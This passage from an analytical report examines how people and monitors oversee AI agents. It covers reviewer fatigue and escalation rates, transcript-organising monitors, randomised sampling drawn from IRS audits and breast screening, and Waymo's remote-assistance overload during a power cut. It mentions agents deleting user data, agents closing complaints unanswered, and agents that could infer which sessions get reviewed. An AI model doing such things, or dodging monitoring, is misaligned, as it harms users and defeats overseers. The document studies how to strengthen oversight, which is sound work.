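An invented example shows how this can make extra escalations harmful. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A monitor ranks the actions by risk. The 25 it ranks riskiest include 6 of the dangerous ones, the next 25 include 2, and each of the last two groups of 25 includes 1. The escalated actions reach the reviewer in random order.

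| Actions escalated | Dangerous actions among them | Average reliability | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 |
| 50 | 8 | 87% | 7.0 |
| 75 | 9 | 67% | 6.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 |

Up to 50 escalations, the reviewer catches more dangerous actions as more are escalated, even though the reviewer's attention declines. Beyond 50, the monitor adds mostly harmless actions, which cause the reviewer to miss more of the dangerous ones. The reviewer catches fewer dangerous actions when all actions are escalated than when a quarter are.

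Turan found a similar curve for every reviewer in the simulation. For a reviewer who began to tire after 10 reviews, the best escalation rate was 64% of actions. At that rate, the reviewer let through 56% of dangerous actions, compared with 69% when the guard escalated everything. For one who began to tire after 50 reviews, the best rate was 72%. That reviewer let through 22% of dangerous actions at the best rate and 39% when the guard escalated everything.

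This result comes from a simulation and depends on how fast reviewers' reliability is assumed to fall. In the invented example, if reliability fell by half a point per review instead of two points, escalating all 100 actions would be best and would catch 8.6 of the 10. An operator who doesn't know how fast its own reviewers tire can't tell whether escalating more actions would help or hurt. Turan also assumes that reviewers are perfect at the start of the day, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the beginning.

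The order of the reviews matters just as much. If the reviewer in the example saw the most suspicious actions first, they would catch 6.0 dangerous actions with 25 escalations, 7.5 with 50, 7.8 with 75 and 8.0 with 100. Extra cases at the end of the day can't affect reviews already finished. Sorting is easy when people review transcripts afterwards, but a gate has to handle actions as the agent proposes them, so the risk of escalating too much applies mainly to gates.

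### Studies of real reviewers

Reviewers' attention can also decline over months, which sorting a day's cases wouldn't prevent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects, writing 11,429 reviews over seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

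Approval of the agents' code may have risen because the agents improved, and the study did not measure code quality. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as carefully as before. The fall in comments is weak evidence against this explanation, however, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The comparison with human authors is more useful because approval of their code in the same projects fell over the period, which makes a general decline in standards unlikely. But that result fits both better agents and less careful review of agents' code. In the statistical analysis, approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date, which favours a change in the reviewers. A clearer test would count the defects that reviewers let through.

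In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who oversaw an agent's work were often highly confident after missing a defect that caused no visible failure, and seeing the previous round's results didn't correct their confidence. Those who found defects tended to spend longer on the task. After a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defect was in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and 1 in 11 is compatible with a true rate of up to 38%. If the pattern is real, planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, might keep reviewers alert for only a task or two.

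Reviewers may also miss dangerous actions simply because they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people looking for targets in images missed a larger share of them when fewer images contained one. In one version of the experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of images contained one. If people judge agents' actions in the same way, a monitor that escalates many harmless actions makes its reviewers more likely to miss dangerous ones, even when they aren't tired.

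Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If each person independently misses 55% of targets, a majority vote of three misses 57%. Letting any one of the three stop the action would reduce misses to 17% but produce more false alarms.

None of these studies varied how many actions a reviewer received in a day and counted how many of the dangerous ones the reviewer caught. Such an experiment would test Turan's curve directly and let operators use a measured decline instead of an assumed one.

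### Pointing reviewers to the decisive steps

Reviewers tire sooner and find less when they have to search a long transcript for the one decision that matters. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps with this search. A program divides the record into small pieces, such as a paragraph of the agent's reply or a command with its result. It groups the pieces that belong to the same user request, showing what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported. It then groups related requests into tasks and links tasks that refer to each other. The program uses no language model, and every piece keeps a reference to its place in the original record. A language model then reads the organised record, identifies the decision the user most needs to check, and cites the evidence for it.

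To test the method, the researchers took 100 real coding sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did. For example, an agent cleaning up a session might have deleted saved data that the user wanted to keep. The monitor saw only the record before the objection. Across eight models, the monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in about 50% of sessions when they read the raw record and 56% when they read the organised one. All eight improved, but the best models reached only 61%.

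Long sessions were harder. With the raw record, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of the sessions and 42% on the longest third. Organising the record raised the average on the longest third to 53%. The method helped where reviewers need it most, though long sessions were still harder than short ones.

The researchers ran two further experiments on code. In one, they removed requirements from a project's documentation and asked the monitors which behaviours the documentation no longer specified. In the other, they made five changes to each project that altered its documented behaviour but still passed the existing tests. The organised record helped every model locate the relevant code in both experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at locating the altered code with the organised record, but described the changes no more accurately.

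All the sessions in the main test contained a decision worth checking. To measure false alarms, Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 sessions that contained one and 50 that didn't:

| Model | Record | Flagged when a check was needed | Flagged when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Organised | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | Raw | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | Organised | 58% | 30% |
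| GLM-5.3 | Raw | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | Organised | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything, so its high detection rate is not very informative. GLM-5.3 improved most with the organised record. If one session in ten needed a check, about 27% of its alerts would be justified with that record, compared with about 12% with the raw one.

Sun and colleagues also added the tool to Codex and tried it on five research tasks adapted from known failures. In one, data reserved for testing a model had leaked into its training, which made a new method look better than it was. Codex alone never told the user about the central problem, but with the tool it did in all five tasks. Because the researchers chose tasks with known problems, the results show that the tool can work but not how often it would.

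These tests measured whether models find the right decision, not whether people then judge it better. The 100 sessions include only decisions that a user noticed and objected to, which may be easier to find than the ones users overlook.

Even so, a monitor that points to the right place only half the time could save reviewers a great deal of work. The typical session in the longest third contains about 86,000 tokens, which take more than four hours to read. In that time, a person could spend five minutes on the highlighted steps of each of 50 such sessions. If each session contained one bad decision, the monitor pointed to it 53% of the time, and the reviewer recognised 80% of those, the reviewer would catch about 21 bad decisions. Reading a single session in full would catch one at most. But the reviewer would miss the 23 or so bad decisions that the monitor didn't highlight, because five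 minutes per session leaves no time to look for them.

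## Tax audits and breast screening: risk-based checks tested at scale

Few companies that run agents know how many bad actions their reviewers never looked at. Tax authorities and breast-screening programmes can't examine every case closely either, but they have much better figures on what they miss. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some returns because they look suspicious and others at random. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, researchers used an AI risk score to decide how many radiologists would read each woman's images, then counted the cancers that were found later.

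### How the IRS picks returns to audit

The IRS scores individual returns with a formula called the Discriminant Function, or DIF, which predicts how likely an audit is to significantly change the tax owed. *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019), a review by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), explains how staff use the scores. They divide returns into classes by income or assets and select the highest-scoring returns in each class first. Experienced examiners then screen these returns, discard those that don't warrant an audit, and note which items to examine. They have to find the suspicious items themselves because the score covers the whole return.

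Newer IRS models mostly work the same way. Most of those used against fraud and underpayment produce a score or recommendation, and an official decides what to do, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. In one exception, software automatically pauses a refund if the return may involve identity theft, and an employee reviews the case afterwards. Leaving this decision to software is fairly safe because the employee can lift the pause. Pausing most payments that an agent proposes would be fairly safe for the same reason.

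A high score doesn't guarantee an audit. In fiscal year 2016, the IRS's small-business division closed 11,212 of the 37,236 DIF returns meant for its field examiners without auditing them. It had ordered 8,151 of those returns but classed them as excess inventory. The division gave DIF audits whatever staff time remained after other priorities, much as busy reviewers do with a monitor's less urgent flags.

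TIGTA also checked whether audits of higher-scoring returns produced more extra tax. It split the audited returns in each of 11 classes into four score ranges. The top range produced the most extra tax per return in only 4 classes, and chance alone would put it first in about 3. The IRS disagreed that the results could help it improve the score. The test is harsh, because DIF predicts how likely a change is rather than how large, one class contained only 25 returns, and every return had already scored high enough for an audit. But a reviewer with a full queue relies on the score to rank cases that have already scored high. A risk score for agents might separate the riskiest 1% of actions from the rest and still be little help in choosing among that 1%.

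### Why it also audits at random

The IRS's National Research Program audits a random sample of returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to train the DIF formula. It divides returns into groups and samples each at its own rate, much as an overseer could set a separate rate for each of an agent's risk tiers. TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) lists 88 groups for tax year 2017, based on features such as income and business activity. The chance of selection ranged from 1 in 58,692, in a group of 65.6 million returns, to 1 in 138, in a group of 46,630.

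A contractor enters a starting number, called a *seed*, into software that generates 200 million random numbers between 0 and 1. Each week, a program sorts the new returns by taxpayer number and assigns each one the next random number. It selects a return if that number is no higher than the sampling rate for the return's group. For example, the rate in the 1-in-138 group is about 0.0072, so a return assigned 0.00085 is audited.

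Anyone with the seed can repeat the draw and check it. In 2022, after a news outlet questioned whether the selection had been random, a second contractor repeated the draws for 2017 and 2019 and got the same returns. But the IRS had later cut each sample from more than 10,900 returns to 4,000 without recording the new seeds beforehand. Each seed had about a 37% chance of keeping a given return, so someone trying to keep a particular taxpayer in the sample would have needed about three tries on average. TIGTA found no misconduct. An operator that samples agents' transcripts could avoid this doubt by giving the seed to someone outside the team before the draw. It should also keep the seed from the agents, which might otherwise work out which sessions a person will read.

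Random sampling can also leave out a whole category by accident. The 2019 program didn't account for a new tax form for older people, so the IRS had to select about 770 of those returns separately. A company's sample could likewise miss the actions of an agent tool that logs them in a new format.

In 2016, random audits took up 22% of the time that field examiners in the IRS's small-business division spent on individual returns. The IRS has since made the sample much smaller. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports 45,000 returns in 2001, 14,200 in 2015 and 4,000 in 2021. With the same design, cutting the sample from 14,200 returns to 4,000 nearly doubles the margin of error.

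IRS examination and collection staff also fell from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the agency started about 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025. When a review budget shrinks this fast, random checks are an obvious thing to cut because they find the fewest problems per hour. An operator of AI agents should therefore decide in advance how many random checks to protect from cuts.

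### Dividing by the chance of selection

If some actions are more likely to be checked than others, simply adding up the findings gives the wrong total. The correction is to divide each finding by its chance of being checked. If $p_i$ is that chance for the $i$th bad action found, then

$$\text{estimated number of bad actions} = \sum_i \frac{1}{p_i}.$$

Each bad action found at a selection rate of 1 in 100 counts as 100, because on average 99 others like it went unchecked. Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

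Suppose agents take 100,000 actions in a week. Reviewers check all 1,000 high-risk actions and find 20 bad ones. They also check a random 1% of the 99,000 low-risk actions and find 2.

| | Actions | Checked | Bad actions found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Low risk | 99,000 | 990 | 2 | 200 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,990 | 22 | 220 |

About 91% of the bad actions are in the low-risk group, which reviewers barely checked, even though a high-risk action is ten times as likely to be bad. Reporting only the 22 bad actions found would understate the total tenfold. Applying the 1.1% rate of bad actions among those checked to all 100,000 would give about 1,100, which is five times the actual number.

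The estimate of 200 bad low-risk actions is very uncertain because it rests on two findings. The 95% interval runs from about 24 to about 720, so the total number of bad actions could be from 44 to 740. Even at the bottom of that range, slightly more than half of the bad actions are low-risk. If the true number of bad low-risk actions is 200, there is a 13% chance that the sample contains none, and the estimated total would then be 20.

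The standard error of such an estimate, as a share of the estimate, is roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of findings. It falls from 71% with 2 findings to 20% with 25. Reviewers would have to check about 12,400 low-risk actions to expect 25 findings. At five minutes each, that would take about 1,030 hours rather than 83. An operator could instead combine the results of 12 or 13 weekly samples, if the agents don't change much in that time.

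The calculation counts bad actions, not the damage they do. If a bad high-risk action does 20 times as much damage as a bad low-risk one, the 20 high-risk actions do twice as much damage as the 200 others. To estimate total damage, the operator would divide the damage from each bad action by that action's chance of selection. A single finding can then change the estimate greatly. In the 2019 tax sample, the lowest chance of selection was 1 in 65,005, so finding 10,000 dollars of unpaid tax in one return from that group would add about 650 million dollars to the estimate.

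The method also requires every action to have a known chance of selection above zero. With unequal rates like Anthropic's, one bad exchange counts as 4 if it came from a 25% sample and as 500 if from a 0.2% sample. A transcript a researcher opened on a hunch has no known chance of selection, so it can't be weighted this way.

### Errors that auditors miss

Weighting corrects for the cases nobody checked, but not for errors that reviewers missed in the cases they did check. The IRS's random audits for 2014 to 2016 implied that individuals underpaid by $145 billion a year by underreporting on their returns. The IRS raised this estimate to $278 billion to allow for errors its auditors had missed.

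The IRS estimates how much unreported income its auditors miss by comparing auditors who handle similar returns. If some find much more than others, after allowing for differences between their cases, the IRS scales up the results to match those of a hypothetical best auditor. A company could compare its transcript reviewers in the same way. In the example above, if reviewers recognise only half of the bad actions they check, the estimate rises from 220 to 440.

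The adjustment can't account for problems that every auditor misses. In an IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers screened the same high-income returns as the usual examiners and generally picked out different issues. GAO criticises the IRS for not investigating why its auditors miss so much. Officials in the division that carries out the audits hadn't heard of the adjustment, so it probably did little to improve training.

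### Scores that learn only from their own audits

The IRS doesn't train DIF on the audits that DIF selects. If it did, the score could miss new kinds of error. Suppose a large retailer trains a risk score for its complaints agent on past reviews, which mostly uncovered wrong refunds. After an update, the agent starts closing complaints without answering them, 3 times in every 1,000 actions. These closures get low risk scores because no reviewer has ever marked closing a complaint as bad. Reviewers check only the 500 highest-scoring actions each week, so they never see the new problem, and the next version of the score is trained on reviews that don't include it. The score still appears to work well because reviewers keep finding wrong refunds.

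If the retailer instead chose 50 of the 500 actions at random, reviewers would have a 14% chance of seeing at least one wrongly closed complaint in any week, and a 95% chance over 20 weeks.

Even a score trained on random audits becomes outdated if nobody repeats them. According to Bennett's *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study*, the IRS relied for 14 years on audits of 1988 returns. After the IRS updated its formulas with newer random audits, TIGTA (2009) found that audits were becoming more productive.

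The IRS now uses AI to look for new kinds of error. For tax year 2021, it drew 1,500 returns at random from groups based partly on how much each return might reveal about errors that recent audits had rarely or never covered. Every return had some chance of selection, so the IRS can still weight the results. It chose another 2,500 because auditing them seemed likely to change the tax owed by a large amount. Dividing the sample this way is sensible, but GAO found that the IRS had stopped using the old method before evaluating the new one and had no written plan for the evaluation. An operator that changes how it samples transcripts should run both methods side by side, as the IRS did for 2019, and compare the results before dropping the old one.

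### One set of audits for both purposes

The IRS uses separate audits to collect tax and to measure how much goes unpaid. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could do both. Working with the IRS, they used random audits from 2006 to 2014 and already knew how much tax each had recovered. For each year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, received their results after a delay, and estimated the average underpayment across all the returns. The choices were random for the first two years, to give the algorithm initial data.

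The simplest strategy, *greedy*, always audits the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. Another replaces about a tenth of these with random choices. The researchers' own method, *adaptive bin sampling*, groups returns by predicted risk and draws more often from the riskier groups. A setting controls how strongly it favours them. Within a group, each return is equally likely to be chosen. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the researchers can correct for the uneven sampling by dividing each result by that chance.

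They repeated each test on 20 random subsets of the data:

| Choice of audits | Tax found, millions of dollars | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found under 200 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 12.7 | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | 43.6 | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with some random, estimated by a model | 41.3 | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same, estimated from the random part only | 41.3 | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
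| Adaptive bin sampling | 41.5 | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, less focused on risk | 40.5 | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The average error shows whether a method tends to be wrong in one direction, and the spread (a standard deviation) shows how much its estimates vary between repetitions. Every method except all-random auditing found about the same amount of tax, allowing for chance. Adaptive bin sampling therefore almost eliminated systematic error in the estimate while losing little or no tax revenue.

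However, its individual estimates vary widely because a few low-risk returns each stand in for many others, as in the estimate of 200 bad actions. Combining average error and spread gives a typical error of about 25% for the less focused version of adaptive bin sampling and about 10% for the mostly greedy strategy with a model's estimate. For a single year, the model's biased estimate would usually be closer to the truth.

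Henderson and colleagues still think many public uses require estimates that are guaranteed to be unbiased. Averaging repeated estimates reduces random variation but not bias, and an agency can't measure the bias without an unbiased estimate for comparison. A company monitoring agents might reasonably use the model's estimate from week to week, then check it against weighted samples collected over several months. It would need to check again after replacing the agent's model, because the bias may have changed.

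Greedy selection found the most tax in this test and didn't develop blind spots. The researchers suggest that its prediction errors and the changing mix of returns led it to audit a variety of returns anyway. It also started with two years of random audits and chose about one return in twenty, a far larger share than the IRS can audit. The researchers warn that it might not explore enough in a larger population. The experiment is good evidence that a few random checks improve the estimate, but it doesn't show that a score trained only on the audits it selected is safe.

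Another strategy gave extra weight to returns whose predicted audit results were uncertain. This led to more audits of people with high incomes but recovered no more tax, probably because the model's errors were larger for high incomes. Escalating an agent's action just because a monitor's assessment is uncertain could waste reviewers' time in the same way.

### One radiologist or two

Most women who attend breast screening don't have cancer, so radiologists, like people who review agents, see few real cases. The Swedish trial randomly assigned half the women to standard practice, in which two radiologists read every woman's images, and half to reading with AI support. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the software scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10, and only those with a score of 10 went to two radiologists.

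About 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That works out to about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The measured reduction was 44%, so the allocation rule accounts for nearly all of it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The detection rates per 1,000 women come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

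| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer wrongly flagged | 1.5% | 1.5% |

*Interval cancers* are those found between screenings or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are the best measure of what screening missed. The AI group had 12% fewer, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a reduction due to AI. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was worse by more than 20%, and it ruled that out.

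A company that wants to review fewer of its agents' actions could use the same kind of test. It would decide beforehand how much extra harm it could accept, randomly assign sessions to the old and new levels of review, and adopt the new level only if the results ruled out a larger increase in harm. Such a test needs many cases. Even with 106,000 women, the screening comparison was based on about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other.

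The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer found later. Two random groups of this size should contain about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones probably had counterparts in the other group that were still undiagnosed when follow-up ended. Some of these cancers would have become dangerous later, and others might never have caused illness. A monitor for agents could similarly raise its measured recall by finding many minor violations while preventing little damage, so operators should also count the damage discovered later.

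### What the trial leaves open

The software allocated readers and, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes, also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial compared this whole package with standard reading, so its results don't show how well the allocation rule would work alone. Removing the second reader from 90% of examinations is unlikely to have increased detection, so the marks probably account for much of the improvement. Without them, the same allocation rule might have missed more cancers than standard reading. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third group in which the score determined the number of readers but the readers saw no marks.

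The trial also tested a change from two readers to one, so a trained specialist still looked at every woman's images. Most agent actions have no human reader. The results support using a score to decide which cases get a second reviewer, but they provide little evidence about the effects of letting 90% of cases through with no reviewer.

Some other studies also support using AI in screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist plus AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. Studies in Denmark and Germany also found about one more cancer per 1,000 women with AI than without it. But the software had different roles in these programmes, so the results don't show how much the Swedish allocation rule contributed.

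A score's apparent accuracy can depend heavily on which cancers researchers use to test it. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined 1,254 cancers. The software gave its top score to 92.7% of those that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40.0% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening. In a separate comparison, a newer version of the Swedish trial's software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version, but the figure for interval cancers barely changed, going from 45.0% to 44.5%.

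Some interval cancers can't be seen on the earlier images, so no software could find them all. Still, a test that uses only incidents staff have already noticed, like OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports, can overstate recall just as much. A company should report recall separately for incidents that earlier checks missed.

### Speed and known outcomes

Both programmes have more time than a company running agents. A radiologist can read an image a few days later without much harm, while an agent waiting for review gets no work done. The IRS published its estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022, which would be far too late for agents whose models change several times a year. But agents produce data much faster. The Swedish trial took 20 months to enrol its participants, while a large coding product could assign the same number of sessions to two levels of review in a day.

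It would be harder to find out which agent sessions had gone wrong. Many cancers that every reader missed eventually cause symptoms, so researchers can still count them. Unpaid tax is less visible, but the IRS can compare many returns with records from employers and banks. People misreport about 1% of income that others report in detail to the IRS, and about 55% of income with little or no such reporting. The equivalent for agents is a record the agent can't change, such as the bank's own list of payments.

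A company could also follow up a random sample of sessions a month after they passed its checks. It would look for restored backups, reversed payments and customer complaints, then trace each one to the action that caused it. The number of problems the checks had missed would be roughly like a count of interval cancers in breast screening, though a leaked file might still go unnoticed.

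## Robotaxis: when many requests for help arrive at once

Unlike a breast image awaiting review, a driverless taxi that hesitates at a junction holds up traffic. Cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, request help from a person in such moments. A Waymo car does this before it acts, whereas Claude Code's auto mode turns to the user only after repeated blocks. Waymo's system works well as long as cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused many of them to need help on the same evening.

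### What the car asks and what a person may decide

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and Waymo were among those that replied. Waymo wrote that a car sends a request when more context might help in an ambiguous situation, even if the car could confidently proceed alone. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the car is clean, while others are for finding a path around an obstacle. Software sends each request to an available remote assistant certified to handle that type.

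The assistant gives advice but doesn't steer or brake. The car compares the advice with what its sensors show and can reject it, for example if a cyclist has moved into the suggested path. For cars stopped on a fast road, specially trained staff also have a tool that can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, though Waymo had used it only in training.

This protects well against advice that has gone out of date, but less well against advice that was wrong from the start. A car that requests help because it is unsure about the scene has little basis for detecting a wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

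The car keeps control while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the question before anyone answers. But when the car asks for confirmation at a dark traffic light, it does not move until someone answers.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Its fleet of 3,000 cars gave over 400,000 rides a week, with about one assistant for every 43 cars. A signal typically took 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. The full exchange, including the time a person needed to look and reply, took "a matter of seconds" on average.

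All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars get help, but Waymo's staffing sets an upper limit for its cars. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or about 106 seconds per ride. If each request takes 20 seconds, staff can answer at most about five per ride on average. The real number is presumably much lower, because staff need some idle time and part of the team handles collisions and towing.

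### The power cut of December 2025

The power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation first, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings evidently went well.

Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Some traffic lights were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for about five hours. Around 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual number and answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at dark junctions. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended rides and sped up its efforts to park cars or call them back to the depot.

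Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help, for a total of at least 53 hours. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff retrieved the other cars by hand. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The city's records give more detail on how the waiting affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. The agency says its staff had more urgent things to do than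 record every incident, and that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides. Suspending rides does not help a car already waiting at a junction, and cars returning to the depot may have had to cross more dark traffic signals.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the waiting, since Waymo had designed the cars to request help and wait for an answer. The fleet could send more requests than Waymo's staff could answer. The cars' link to the staff was also at risk because the power cut affected cellular networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports.

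Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo's product director told city officials that cars in such an outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative couldn't say how many people it had added. Since July 2026, state law has required companies to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds.

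Marking the region probably helps more than the alert. According to Waymo's timeline, requests did not become unusual until around 5 pm, so an alert would have gained Waymo less than an hour. Someone who knew about the power cut could have marked the region soon after noon.

### How many people a fleet needs

The average number of people busy answering requests is

$$a = \lambda h,$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of requests per hour and $h$ is the time each one takes, in hours. Suppose each car in an invented fleet of 3,000 sends a one-minute request every two hours. That makes 1,500 requests an hour, which keeps 25 people busy. If each car sends four an hour, there are 12,000 requests and the company needs 200 people.

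Exactly 25 people wouldn't be enough for the first fleet. Requests bunch together by chance, and staff can't use a quiet minute to answer questions that nobody has asked yet. If $c$ people are on duty and an arriving request has a chance $P$ of having to wait, the average wait across all requests is

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{P\,h}{c-a}.$$

A standard result in queueing theory, the Erlang C formula, gives $P$ when requests arrive independently and their lengths vary randomly around the average. For $a = 25$ and one-minute requests:

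| People on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 78% | 47 seconds |
| 30 | 25% | 3 seconds |
| 35 | 4% | 0.2 seconds |

Ten spare people are therefore enough to make waiting rare, provided that one car's uncertainty has nothing to do with another's.

### When every car asks at once

A power cut breaks that condition. Suppose it affects 800 of the 3,000 cars, and each of these asks a one-minute question after every five minutes of driving. Answering them all immediately would take 133 people, plus 18 for the cars elsewhere, or about 151 in total. If this lasts two hours, the weekly average rises only from 25 people to 26.5, so a manager who looked at weekly averages would see no reason to hire anyone.

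With 35 people on duty and 18 of them busy with cars elsewhere, the other 17 can answer 17 requests a minute from cars in the blackout. Each of the 800 cars then gets an answer about once every 47 minutes and drives for only five of those minutes. At any moment, about 85 cars are moving and 715 are standing still. Doubling the staff to 70 would still leave about 540 standing. Waymo's cars did much better because they requested help at only some of the dark signals.

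Waits in a queue like this also stay short while the 800 cars together send well under 17 questions a minute, then lengthen abruptly, with little warning, as demand approaches that number. That may be why Waymo's trouble started only after five hours, although the company doesn't explain the timing.

Waymo introduced its confirmation checks during early deployment, out of what it calls "an abundance of caution". If 50 cars had been in the blackout instead of 800, the checks would have occupied only about eight people. The cost threshold for escalation applies to each request separately, but in a surge each request also lengthens the wait for every car behind it in the queue. A rule that was sensible for a small fleet can therefore become too cautious as the fleet grows, even if the cars drive just as well.

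### Ways to cope and their costs

The company can give each car a safe default for when no answer comes. If nobody responds to one of Aurora's trucks, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose contact with staff. By Waymo's account, the main problem in December was slow answers, so it might have helped to set a deadline after which the car stops waiting and uses the default. But a car in the middle of a junction has nowhere to pull over, so it should ask early enough that the deadline passes before it enters. The default also strands the passenger, and someone may have to collect the car.

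Standing still is a poor default for a robotaxi in traffic, and its battery limits how long it can wait. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that idled in holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out, then blocked the road for hours.

Staff can also apply one answer to many identical requests, as Waymo now does when it marks a blackout. Confirming 7,000 crossings separately, at a minute each, would take 117 hours of staff time. Ten people could each spend ten minutes checking a single instruction to the fleet, which would take less than two hours of staff time in total.

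However, a mistake in a shared answer spreads just as fast. If staff are wrong once in 1,000 answers, 7,000 separate answers contain about seven mistakes. A single shared answer with the same error rate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at every junction. The requests may also differ. During the power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where taking turns as at a four-way stop would be wrong.

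Waymo's cars have since had trouble with hand signals. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its cars to improve how they respond to manual traffic control. The recall followed a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered 4,488 cars. The collision may be unrelated to the blackout update, but it shows why a fleet-wide instruction needs exceptions that each car can recognise for itself.

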